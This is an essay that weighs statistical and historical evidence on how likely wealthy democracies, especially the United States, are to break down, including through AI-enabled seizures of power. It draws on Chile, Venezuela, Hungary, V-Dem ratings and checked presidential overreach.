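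The best-known defence of income's effect on democracy predates this criticism. In *Endogenous Democratization* (2003), Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied to Przeworski and Limongi, who thought that income kept democracies alive but didn't create them. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, Boix and Stokes found that it did both. They also identified a selection problem. By 1950, when Przeworski and Limongi's data begin, many of the countries that growth was going to make democratic had already democratized, which left few rich dictatorships to study.

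Boix answered the four economists in *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011). Using data from the early nineteenth century onwards, he found that income still mattered after he included a constant for each country, though less in countries that were already developed. In *Reestablishing the Income-Democracy Nexus* (2011), Jess Benhabib, Alejandro Corvalan and Mark Spiegel pointed out that democracy scores have a maximum. A country with the top score can't improve on it however much its economy grows, so in an ordinary regression, decades of growth in such countries count as evidence that income has no effect. When they used a method that allows for the maximum, the relationship between income and democracy reappeared, even with a constant for each country.

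Scholars who argue that income protects democracy seem to be right that it has some effect, but they have not shown that it accounts for most of the safety of rich democracies. *Global Challenges to Democracy*, a volume on recent backsliding, casts doubt on the idea that prosperity makes a country immune.

This dispute matters less for an ordinary forecast, because the country constants stand for lasting differences between countries that a forecaster can use. Whether the United States owes its long record to its income or to something it inherited, the record predicts equally well as long as neither changes. The dispute does matter if the sceptic adds that AI will make rich countries much richer and therefore safer still, because that is a claim about what income causes. If the four economists are right, nothing in their data supports that claim, and if Boix is right, the extra safety would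 be small.

### Chile in 1973

Chile's democracy looked secure before the 1973 coup. *September 11, 1973* (Schlotterbeck 2024) describes a country with uninterrupted democratic rule since 1932, where elections took place on schedule, the press was free and the army, unlike most in Latin America, stayed out of politics.

Chile's democracy even survived a coup plot in 1970. The socialist Salvador Allende had won the most votes for president, and Congress had to confirm him. Conspirators with CIA support planned to kidnap General René Schneider, the head of the armed forces, and blame the left, which they hoped would provoke a coup. They killed him instead. When it came out who was responsible, the armed forces and Congress rallied behind Allende's confirmation. An observer that November could have argued, by the standard of Gunther and his co-authors, that this showed Chile's democracy was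 consolidated.

Less than three years later, the military bombed the presidential palace and seized power. Allende had believed that the army would not intervene. His predecessor, Eduardo Frei, had assumed that if the army did intervene, it would not stay in power, but the dictatorship lasted seventeen years.

Chilean democracy was then 41 years old, twice the age at which Svolik finds that the risk of a coup falls. The coup doesn't contradict his estimate, because at a risk of 1 in 200 a year, a hundred such democracies would still suffer one every two years on average. Chile may have been unlucky.

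Scholars have since revised their view of Chile before the coup. In the 1980s, social scientists living under the dictatorship began to question the "myth of Chilean exceptionalism". Historians drew attention to a 1948 law that banned the Communist Party and took the vote from about 40,000 people, and to the state's repeated use of emergency powers and violence against the poor. To these scholars, the coup looked less like an aberration. Navia (2022), in *Living in Actually Existing Democracies*, considers Chile's present democracy more consolidated than the one the army destroyed.

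Some of this reappraisal is hindsight, but observers in 1970 knew about the ban on the Communists and gave it little weight. According to Schlotterbeck, Chilean democracy lasted as long as social relations on the large rural estates stayed as they were, and in 1967 Frei's government passed a land reform that threatened them. If so, democracy had depended on a bargain with the landowners, and nobody could have learned from a count of its peaceful years that the bargain was ending.

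### Venezuela after 1998

A 1990 textbook, *The Politics of Latin American Development*, followed a chapter called "Chile: democracy destroyed" with one called "Venezuela: democracy preserved". The second title had some basis, since Venezuelan democracy in the 1960s scored close to American democracy on some indices (Corrales 2024, *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999–2021*).

Two coup attempts failed in Venezuela in 1992. Hugo Chávez, a lieutenant colonel who had taken part, won the presidential election of 1998. A new constitution in 1999 lengthened his term and abolished the Senate. In 2004 his party enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 seats to 32 and filled the new ones. A year later the court appointed the members of the electoral council, which the constitution did not allow. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, leaving the ruling party with every seat. Corrales classifies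 Venezuela as a semi-autocracy by 2006 and as fully authoritarian from 2015. As Svolik's results would suggest, a democracy nearly forty years old had survived two coup attempts and then fallen to an elected president.

Unlike Chile's democracy, Venezuela's had lost some of its reputation before it fell. In 1996, two years before Chávez won, O'Donnell wrote that the executive, Congress, parties and courts there had once followed their formal rules fairly closely but no longer did. Scholars still disagree about the 1990s. Corrales reports that some think institutions were decaying beyond repair and that this led to Chávez. Others think the system was opening up, with a freer press and more regional elections, and that without those changes the old parties would have kept an outsider like him from winning.

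O'Donnell's judgement was on record early enough for a forecaster to use it, but most of the rethinking about Chile came too late. Forecasters can already use the recent downgrades of the United States by Polity and V-Dem. If a sceptic sets those downgrades aside now and relies on the country's two centuries of survival, they can't fairly cite them later to explain why a breakdown doesn't count against the theory.

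### Why a survivor is still a good bet

The sceptic's best reply is that a forecast doesn't need a causal explanation. Przeworski and his colleagues took this approach in *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996). They asked what should be true of a randomly chosen country this year for it to be a democracy next year, and answered by counting which regimes survived and which fell over 4,318 country-years. The first condition on their list is that the country is already a democracy. Others include affluence, growth with moderate inflation, and parliamentary institutions.

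In the group of fragile and sturdy democracies, a new member has a 46% chance of breaking down within 30 years. One that has already lasted 50 years has a 20% chance of breaking down in the next 30, even though surviving did nothing to strengthen it. A forecaster can therefore sensibly assign the older democracy a lower risk without knowing whether it became safer over time or was sturdy from the start.

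This reply works only while whatever makes the democracy safe stays in place, and a record of survival doesn't show what that is. Sturdy democracies may have an annual hazard of 0.5% because soldiers and officials refuse to help a usurper, or because hardly anyone in such a country thinks seizing power is worth the trouble. On either explanation, the chance of lasting 50 years is 0.995^50, or 78%. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore exactly one, and no length of survival would help a forecaster choose between them. Fifty years of survival are still strong evidence that something protects the country, because they are about ten times as likely in a sturdy democracy as in a fragile one.

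Suppose AI then allows a usurper to do without soldiers and officials. If their refusal to cooperate was what prevented a takeover, the annual hazard might rise to the 5% of a fragile democracy, and the risk over 30 years would go from 14% to 79%. If takeovers were rare because few people wanted to seize power, and AI doesn't make power more tempting, the risk stays at 14%. These figures are only an illustration, but a forecaster couldn't work out from any survival record, however long, how much weight to give each explanation.

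Evidence about the cause has to come from cases in which a suspected protection failed or took effect. Chile's land reform may be one. Another is Venezuela in April 2002, when Chávez's government told the military to repress mass protests. The military refused and asked him to resign, then restored him in less than 48 hours. The refusal removed him briefly but did not stop his takeover, most of which he carried out by putting loyalists into the courts, the electoral council and the state oil company. Obedient machines would have helped Chávez that April but would probably have been of little use to him in most of what followed.

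## Small samples and changing conditions in wealthy democracies

Even if whatever has protected rich, old democracies stays in place, a forecaster has to estimate how low their risk of breakdown is. Because none of them has broken down, dividing breakdowns by country-years gives a rate of zero, which is implausible. She can instead ask how high the risk could have been without making a record of no breakdowns surprising.

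### What zero breakdowns can establish

If the hazard is h and every country-year is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no breakdown in n country-years is (1 − h)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any hazard that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest hazard they can't rule out is the one that satisfies

(1 − h)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when n is large the answer is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

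As an illustration, 30 rich democracies would accumulate 1,500 country-years in half a century. If none of them broke down, the upper bound on the risk would be 3/1,500, or 0.2% a year, which is about 6% over 30 years. This is the highest risk compatible with the record, not an estimate of the true risk, which could be far lower because a record without breakdowns sets no lower bound above zero.

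A best guess needs a starting assumption. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary breakdown and one imaginary year of survival to the record. After s breakdowns in n country-years, the estimated hazard for the next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/1,502, or 0.07%. The forecaster adds each quiet year to the record as it passes, so her chance of 30 quiet years in a row is

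1501/1502 × 1502/1503 × … × 1530/1531 = 1501/1531

and the risk of a breakdown is 2.0%. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a breakdown and half a survival instead, which gives 1.0%.

Laplace's rule amounts to assuming beforehand that every hazard from 0 to 100% is equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on the extremes. Neither describes what anyone thinks about rich democracies. Until a breakdown happens, the first estimate stays about twice the second however much data comes in. (Laplace's 2.0% is also Davidson's guess for the United States without AI, but the match means little when the 1,500 is made up.)

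Przeworski and Limongi's data include 736 country-years of democracy above the Argentine income line, with no collapses. That record puts the upper bound on the risk of collapse at 0.4% a year, or about 11% over 30 years. The American record alone sets a looser limit. Treisman counts 218 years of American democracy on the Polity scale, and that many years without a breakdown can't rule out a risk of 1.4% a year, or 34% over 30 years.

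Treisman's models produce hazards of 0.04% (Polity) and 0.00002% (Lexical Index) by measuring how the hazard falls as democracies get richer and older, and then extending the curve. Without that extrapolation, a record with no breakdowns would have to cover about 7,500 country-years of democracies like the United States to establish a bound as low as 0.04%, and 15 million to establish the Lexical Index figure. The Polity model uses 3,656 country-years, from democracies at every level of income. Extrapolating is reasonable, and the fall in the hazard is good evidence that the risk in rich democracies is low. But it is poor evidence of how low, because few breakdowns happened at or near that level of income. In the Polity data, 73% of breakdowns occurred in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had an income below $10,000 per head.

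One of Treisman's own tables shows the problem with trying to estimate too much from so few events. When he added inequality, state capacity and oil income to the model for V-Dem's liberal democracies, it estimated that having a president multiplies the hazard by about 10^−109, a protective effect no constitution could have. He notes that there were too few cases for the calculation to converge.

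### Why country-years are not independent

The rule of three counts Switzerland in 1985 and Switzerland in 1986 as two separate tests, although the country's wealth, institutions and neighbours hardly changed in between. Fifty years without a seizure of power in Switzerland are good evidence about Switzerland but much weaker evidence about the United States. For estimating the risk in the United States, the number of different countries observed matters more than the number of years.

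Countries also share protections. Most rich democracies have been allies of the United States since the Second World War, and many belong to the European Union. If these ties discouraged coups, hundreds of country-years without a coup have the same cause, and these countries could all lose that protection at the same time. The protection may not apply to the United States at all, because it is the ally the others relied on.

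A single shock can also hit several democracies at once. Treisman's list of democracies that ended through invasion includes Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Norway, all in 1940. These are five breakdowns in a simple count, but the German army caused all of them. AI could also be a shared shock, because companies sell the same systems in many countries at once.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the first of these problems. If n observations come in groups of m, and members of the same group resemble each other with correlation ρ, the observations carry roughly as much information as

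n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With thirty countries and fifty years each, a correlation of just 0.08 reduces 1,500 country-years to about 300. A group without breakdowns gives no way to measure ρ, so the 300 is as illustrative as the 1,500. The formula also ignores alliances and shared shocks, which would lower the number further.

| Independent country-years, no breakdowns | Upper bound, yearly | Upper bound, 30 years | Laplace's rule, 30 years | Jeffreys prior, 30 years |
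|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 736 | 0.4% | 11% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% | 9.1% | 4.7% |

The difference between the first and last rows can determine whether the record rules out a given level of risk. Suppose rich democracies have always had a 10% risk of breakdown over 30 years, or about 0.35% a year. If the 1,500 country-years were independent, the chance of seeing no breakdown would be about 0.5%, which is low enough to reject that estimate. If they carry only as much information as 300 independent country-years, the chance is 35%, which is too high to reject it.

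Dependence between country-years makes the estimate less certain without making breakdown more likely, and Treisman accounts for part of it. His margins of error allow for similarity between years within one unbroken spell of democracy, and his models include how democratic a country's neighbours are. Democratic neighbours seemed to help in some datasets but not in others. Even so, the 26% is not a forecast, and a sceptic can fairly say that it ignores everything known about poorer democracies, including the steady decline in risk as they grow richer.

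### Coups, takeovers and the end of the Cold War

All these figures rest on the assumption that the risk of democratic breakdown is the same today as it was in 1955. But democratic breakdown appears to be non-stationary, meaning that its probabilities change over time, at least in how it happens.

Treisman classified 195 cases in which a country fell below the Polity threshold or lost Freedom House's "free" rating. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, 44% were coups and 49% were takeovers by incumbents. In the Freedom House data, which start in 1972, 23% were coups and 76% were takeovers by incumbents. He attributes the shift to a steep fall in coups and finds no historically unusual rise in takeovers. If he is right, takeovers make up a growing share of a shrinking total, which does not by itself show that the danger is increasing.

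He also modelled coups and takeovers separately. With income, growth and other factors held constant, the hazard of a coup after 1989 was between 0.28 and 0.49 times its earlier level, depending on the dataset, while the hazard of a takeover was between 1.6 and 2.8 times its earlier level. None of these changes is statistically significant, so they may be noise, though their direction is the same in all three datasets, which is some evidence that they are real. They partly cancel out in the models that combine both kinds of breakdown, where the end of the Cold War seems to have had no consistent effect.

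It is unclear how much weight to give data from before 1990. All of Przeworski and Limongi's 736 country-years without a democratic breakdown fall within the Cold War, when the superpowers supported friendly governments and helped to overthrow others, as the CIA did in Iran. Treisman notes that international support for democracy was stronger afterward. A forecaster who thinks political conditions changed in 1989 has good reason to give the older data less weight.

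Halving the weight of an observation for every 20 years of its age makes the 1,500 country-years count as about 725 and doubles the upper bound to 0.4% a year. A country's record then counts for at most about 29 years, however long it is, so two centuries of American democracy add little to what the last few decades show. But the same discounting lowers the estimate for coups, because many of them happened during the Cold War.

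The argument for keeping the old data is that the link between wealth and democratic survival seems to have outlasted the Cold War. Treisman's simple model used only income and state capacity. It predicted the number of Polity breakdowns after 1999 correctly and came close for Freedom House (24 predicted, 22 actual) and the Lexical Index (30 predicted, 31 actual), but it predicted far too few for V-Dem. Adding growth and a country's democratic history raised the V-Dem prediction to 46, against 40 actual breakdowns, but made the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many. Treisman also points out that the median income of democracies fell from about $20,000 in 1981 to under $10,000 in 1994, as poorer countries became democratic. Some increase in failures after that would be expected even if the risk at each level of income stayed the same.

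Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that a bigger change is coming because elites shared power when they needed mass armies and educated workers, and automation could remove both needs. Von Knebel cites 36 democratic breakdowns since the early 1990s as a sign that democracies are already less resilient. But this number doesn't by itself show that democracies fail at a higher rate, because there were also far more of them that could fail. According to the V-Dem Institute, the world had 36 democracies in 1975 and 95 at the peak in 2016.

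Changing conditions widen the plausible range for the annual risk of democratic breakdown in both directions. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 0.1% a year, or 3% over 30 years. She then decides that the past is a poor guide and that the true annual risk is equally likely to be five times lower or five times higher. The 30-year risk is then either 0.6% or 14%, which averages about 7%. Her estimate has more than doubled because multiplying a small risk by five adds much more than dividing it by five takes away. That may be a good reason to take precautions, but the 7% is not evidence that democracies have become more fragile.

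### The dispute over expert ratings

Evidence of a real change would have to come from measurements, which political scientists also disagree about. Most reports of a worldwide democratic decline rely on experts' judgments. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) instead uses indicators that two informed people would record the same way, such as whether the governing party lost an election.

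The study found little sign of democratic decline. Ruling parties had been losing elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of a final term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34. Attempts did not become clearly more common over time, and all of them took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes. Governments had been jailing more journalists since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

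Little and Meng suggest that a shift in the experts' standards may explain why the experts see a decline that these indicators don't show. V-Dem usually asks five to ten experts about each country and year, and its statistical model corrects for some being harsher than others. But the model assumes that each expert's harshness stays constant over time. If years of alarming news make all of them harsher together, the change in a country's score is the real change plus the change in their shared bias. Comparing the experts with one another can't reveal this bias, because they have all moved in the same direction. Little and Meng also consider whether leaders now weaken democracy in subtler ways that simple indicators don't pick up, but they think bias accounts for at least part of the gap.

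The journal published a set of replies. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include several leaders of V-Dem, objected that supposedly objective measures often involve much judgment too. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by using observable facts to predict the experts' scores. They found backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested, and the average level of democracy had declined modestly at most.

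In their response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng observe that none of the replies disputed the flat trend in electoral competition. They discuss three attempts to detect bias among experts, which looked separately at those with a stronger interest in the work, those who rated countries just after certain events, and those who changed their ratings. None found that these experts were more pessimistic, but none directly tested for a bias that all experts share and that grows over time. Little and Meng also ask why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have succeeded in weakening rights and institutions, a question that anyone who sees a serious decline ought to answer.

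In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) rejects the idea of objectivity behind their argument and proposes one based on coherence, which she considers better suited to concepts like democracy. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends choosing a measure to suit the question. Ratings leave more room for bias than harder data, which can miss forms of erosion that are difficult to measure.

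That second weakness is serious when judging the risk of an incumbent takeover. A leader can pack the courts and still face elections that the opposition could win. In Venezuela, Chávez kept winning elections while he dismantled the checks on his power, and election results alone can't distinguish a popular president from one whom nobody can remove. Little and Meng's evidence is therefore good evidence against a worldwide collapse of democracy, but weak evidence against the early stages of a takeover in one rich country.

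### The United States in V-Dem's 2026 report

The United States, a wealthy democracy, scored 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025 on the V-Dem Institute's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. The score for how well Congress constrains the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for the courts dropped much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Hungary under Orbán took more than four years to decline as far.

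The election scores didn't change, because V-Dem reassesses most of them only in election years. The 2025 scores still reflect the November 2024 election, which V-Dem considers free and fair, so they contain no information about the November 2026 midterms.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, criticise the V-Dem Institute's report in a commentary printed at the back of it. They stand by the data but think some conclusions about the global decline are overstated. The world average on the index fell from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. They also call the boundaries between regime types arbitrary, including the one behind the headline about the United States losing its status as a liberal democracy, since a country can cross such a boundary with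 a tiny fall in its score. But they describe the American fall as "the big story" and the largest one-year drop in the country's history.

A bias shared by the experts could have inflated the drop. If alarming news makes them rate governments more harshly, the effect should be strongest for the United States, since few governments get as much coverage. But the effect would have to be very large to explain a fall of 0.18 in a single year. Public records also show that President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, though deciding what those numbers mean for democracy still requires judgment.

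A forecaster must now count one case in the country she is forecasting if she defines the event as the loss of liberal democracy, but still none if she defines it as the end of electoral democracy. Under either definition, she may now want to estimate the risk for a democracy that is already declining, and two figures in the V-Dem Institute's report suggest different levels of risk. Of 44 countries now becoming more autocratic, 28 started as democracies, and democracy has already broken down in 15 of those (54%). But about 70% of all declines toward autocracy in the current worldwide wave were eventually reversed.

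The figures are compatible because they count different things. The list of 44 leaves out countries that have turned around, such as Brazil and Poland, so the 54% is too pessimistic as a forecast. But eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years and could still fail. The 70% includes countries that recovered only after democracy had broken down, so it isn't the chance of avoiding a breakdown.

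### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary shows how much can depend on how a single case is classified. The V-Dem Institute rated it a liberal democracy when Orbán took office in 2010. Its score has since fallen by 0.45, the largest drop in the institute's ranking of current declines from a stable starting point, and the institute has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Freedom House stopped rating it "free" at about the same time. But Polity and the Lexical Index had recorded no breakdown in Hungary by the end of Treisman's data. Orbán was out of office by May 2026, after an election in April.

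Hungarian democracy may never have broken down. If the basic test is whether voters can replace the government, a prime minister leaving office after an election is strong evidence that they could. Little and Meng treat incumbents' defeats as perhaps the most important sign of democracy, though they also name Hungary as a country where backsliding has occurred. But incumbents sometimes lose unfair elections even after rigging the rules, because competitive authoritarianism, in Levitsky and Way's sense, makes defeat less likely without ruling it out.

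The other reading is that Hungary's democracy broke down in 2018 and began to recover in 2026. The V-Dem Institute has a category for countries that restore democracy soon after losing it. Mauritius became a borderline autocracy in 2023, changed its government at the 2024 election and was a democracy again in 2025. It is too early to say whether Hungary will do the same. The institute's data stop at the end of 2025, and Poland, where the opposition won in 2023, is still below its 2015 level because some of what the previous government did has been hard to undo.

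To be consistent, a forecaster using V-Dem's threshold should count both a breakdown in 2018 and, if the scores confirm it, a later recovery. She shouldn't delete the breakdown because it ended well, just as she shouldn't decide after a coup that the democracy had never been consolidated. The election changes her estimate of how long a breakdown lasts, but not of how likely one is to begin. Duration matters a great deal for AI, because a takeover that voters can reverse after eight years does far less harm than a permanent one.

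Counting Hungary as a breakdown in the illustrative 1,500 country-years raises the upper bound from 0.2% to 0.3% a year. The best guess for the 30-year risk roughly doubles by Laplace's rule, from 2.0% to 3.9%, and roughly triples with the Jeffreys prior, from 1.0% to 2.9%. Hungary's place in the sample is debatable, because its democracy was only about twenty years old in 2010 and its income in 2018 was less than half that of the United States. Limiting the sample to democracies that have lasted fifty years would exclude Hungary and might return the count of breakdowns to zero, but it would also exclude many country-years without a breakdown, which would raise the upper bound again.

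## Checked executive overreach in the United States as evidence

Survival records leave out failed attempts to seize power, but American history includes some. Presidents have repeatedly tried to take more power than the Constitution or custom gave them, and other people have stopped them. A sceptic can argue that AI would only give a future president a better tool for the same kind of attempt, so the same kind of people would stop it too.

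How far this argument goes depends on who did the stopping and what they needed in order to do it.

### Court-packing and the steel mills

Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, and his Democrats held more than three quarters of the Senate. The Supreme Court had struck down several of his main economic laws, and in February 1937 he asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each justice over 70 who didn't retire, up to six. The Constitution doesn't fix the number of justices, so the plan would have been legal if Congress had agreed. Seven Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee joined three Republicans in rejecting it, and in July the full Senate voted 70 to 20 to send it back to the committee.

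Defeating the bill was harder than the final vote suggests. That spring the Court began to uphold Roosevelt's laws and one of its conservatives announced his retirement, which removed much of the reason for the bill. The Senate majority leader, Joseph Robinson, was still collecting votes for a milder version when he died, eight days before the vote. Roosevelt still got the Court he wanted, because by the middle of 1941 he had appointed seven of its nine members in the ordinary way.

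In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Sawyer complied, and the companies sued him. In June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president this power. Franklin Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices, and Truman would have won if two of the six had voted the other way. He gave the mills back at once, although the Court had no means of forcing him to. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

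### Watergate

Richard Nixon's case began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in June 1972, but his aides were also trying to use the government against his opponents. That September, the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election rival and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe.

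By October 1973 a special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, was demanding recordings that Nixon had made in his office. Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Cox. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox the same evening. The resignations did not prevent the firing, although people remember the episode, which newspapers called the Saturday Night Massacre, as a triumph of official integrity.

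The resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon gave up some of the tapes and accepted a new prosecutor, and the House of Representatives began to consider impeachment. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that he had to hand over more tapes. One showed that he had tried to use the CIA to block the FBI's investigation. Leading Republicans told him the Senate would convict him, and he resigned in August, less than two years after winning 49 states.

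Nixon's resignation depended heavily on the White House tapes. Investigators learned of them only in July 1973, when they asked an aide, Alexander Butterfield, whether the president recorded his conversations. Nixon could have destroyed them before the prosecutor demanded them, and he might then have served out his term.

### The 2020 election

Donald Trump lost the 2020 election to Joe Biden by 232 electoral votes to 306, but Biden's majority depended on a combined lead of only about 43,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. Trump's campaign and its allies filed about sixty lawsuits and lost nearly all of them, some before judges Trump had appointed. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who oversaw Georgia's elections, refused Trump's request to "find" 11,780 votes. Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of Arizona's lower house, refused to help replace the state's electors.

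On January 3, 2021, Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark acting attorney general. Clark, a Justice Department lawyer, wanted to tell Georgia's legislators that the department had serious concerns about the election. Trump decided against appointing him after the department's other leaders said they would resign together. Three days later Vice President Mike Pence, who was presiding over the count in Congress, refused to set aside any electoral votes. Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol and delayed the count by several hours. Afterward, 147 Republicans in Congress voted to reject electors from at least one state.

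Nobody knows what would have happened if Pence had agreed. The House, the Senate and the courts would probably have fought over the result, and Trump might still have lost. But the refusals did him little harm. The Senate fell ten votes short of convicting him after his impeachment, and voters returned him to office in 2024, which ended the federal prosecution. He then granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the riot, and Clark received a senior post in the White House budget office.

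### Troops, court orders and elections since 2025

In June 2025 Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard soldiers and 700 marines to Los Angeles against the wishes of California's governor, and he later ordered Guard deployments to Portland and Chicago. The soldiers obeyed, and the resistance came from the courts. Karin Immergut, a judge Trump had appointed, blocked the Portland deployment. That December, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court voted six to three against letting the Chicago deployment proceed while the case continued. On December 31 Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities. Troops stayed in Washington, DC, where the president commands the Guard himself. Two weeks later he threatened to send soldiers to Minneapolis under the Insurrection Act, a separate law that the ruling had not addressed, but he did not do so that winter.

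The Trump administration obeyed lower courts less reliably than the Supreme Court. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered officials to turn back planes taking Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes landed there anyway. Appeals judges repeatedly halted his contempt proceedings. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration enforcement agency had violated in 74 cases. By contrast, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, officials stopped collecting them, and Trump imposed new ones under a different law.

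In March 2025, Trump ordered that people registering to vote with the federal form must show documents proving their citizenship. Federal judges blocked the order because the Constitution leaves election rules to the states and Congress. In December, Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate rejected a new congressional map that Trump had demanded, with 21 Republicans voting against it. Texas had already adopted a new map that he demanded. In January 2026, FBI agents with a judge's warrant seized Fulton County's ballots from the 2020 election.

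A forecaster could count these confrontations as one case or as dozens, and could reasonably classify several of them as either a success or a failure of the checks on executive power. V-Dem's score for the United States fell sharply during the same year, so if V-Dem's experts are right, blocking particular measures did not prevent a broader decline in democracy.

### Wilmington, disfranchisement and internment

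Other American abuses of power met no effective resistance until the damage was done. In 1898, white and Black politicians governed Wilmington, North Carolina, together. That November, two days after white supremacist Democrats won a state election through fraud and intimidation, armed white men burned the offices of the city's Black newspaper and killed Black residents, with estimates of the dead ranging from about 14 to 300. The attackers forced the mayor and aldermen to resign, and their leader, Alfred Moore Waddell, became mayor the same day. State militia took part. President McKinley sent no help, and no court tried the killers.

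Meanwhile, Southern states were using literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote from their Black citizens. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused a request from Jackson Giles of Alabama to order that he and other Black voters be registered. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a court order would achieve little if most white people in the state intended to keep Black people from voting, and that relief would have to come from the state or Congress. Congress did not provide effective relief until 1965. Treisman's 218 years of American democracy on the Polity scale include this whole period, because Polity rates national institutions.

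In February 1942 Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from any area it chose. It forced out about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, around two thirds of them American citizens, and the government held most of them in camps. The attorney general, Francis Biddle, objected but gave way. Congress, after very little debate, made it a crime to disobey the army's orders. The Supreme Court upheld the removals by six votes to three in December 1944, in *Korematsu v. United States*. In another case the same day, it ruled that the government could not keep detaining citizens whom the government accepted were loyal. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid each survivor $20,000.

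The sceptic's argument is about whether American institutions stop people who abuse power. Wilmington and internment are therefore relevant to it, even though Wilmington was not an act of presidential overreach and Roosevelt did not use internment to stay in power. In both cases the victims were a minority that most voters had no wish to protect, and the officials, judges and legislators mostly went along with the majority.

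### From six out of six to a probability

Suppose the forecaster counts court-packing, the steel seizure, Watergate, the 2020 election, the troop deployments and the 2025 elections order as six attempts, all checked. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to attempts instead of country-years, gives the probability that the next one goes unchecked:

(0 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 1/8

If she adds Wilmington with disfranchisement as one unchecked case and internment as another, it becomes

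(2 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 3/10

The Jeffreys prior gives about 7% and 28%. Both are high for an argument meant to reassure. Six cases also can't rule out a much higher success rate. If 39% of attempts succeeded, six in a row would still fail one time in twenty.

The estimates depend heavily on how the forecaster chooses and groups her cases. If she treats everything since 2025 as one checked attempt, the 1/8 becomes 1/7. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln ignored a ruling by Chief Justice Roger Taney that only Congress could suspend the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court. Adding that as a third unchecked case raises the 3/10 to 4/11. People compile lists like these from famous confrontations, and confrontations become famous partly because somebody resisted. When nobody resists, a new presidential power soon looks normal, and people leave it off the list.

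Laplace's rule also assumes that all the attempts, including the next one, are similar, and that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. But leaders learn from earlier attempts, so a president who has watched one attorney general refuse will choose the next one more carefully.

The figures also don't measure the risk that democracy ends. Six attempts in about 90 years suggest two in the next 30. By Laplace's rule, the chance that at least one of two goes unchecked is

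1 − (7/8 × 8/9) = 2/9

or about 22%. Treisman's V-Dem estimate for the end of American democracy is 2.1% over the same period. The two would agree if roughly one unchecked attempt in ten destroyed democracy, which is not absurd, since national elections continued throughout internment. But a sceptic who wants to infer a low risk of AI-enabled power seizure from checked overreach needs an estimate of that fraction, and six attempts that all failed can't provide one.

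### Why leaders make the attempts they make

Presidents don't pick their attempts at random. Suppose a leader gains G if an attempt succeeds, loses L if it fails, and believes it will succeed with probability p. The attempt is worth making when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which means that p must exceed L / (G + L). If the leader has as much to lose as to gain, p must be above one half. Leaders who judged their chances accurately would then succeed more often than not, and six failures in a row would have a probability below 1 in 64.

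So something in that account is wrong. The leaders may have been overconfident. Truman reportedly had private assurances from the chief justice, Fred Vinson, that he could seize the mills, and Vinson did side with him, in dissent. The list of cases may also leave out successful attempts. Or failure may have had mild consequences for the leaders, which would make even unpromising attempts worthwhile. Of the four, only Nixon lost his office over his attempt. Roosevelt won two more elections after the court-packing defeat, Truman suffered no legal penalty, and Trump returned to the presidency.

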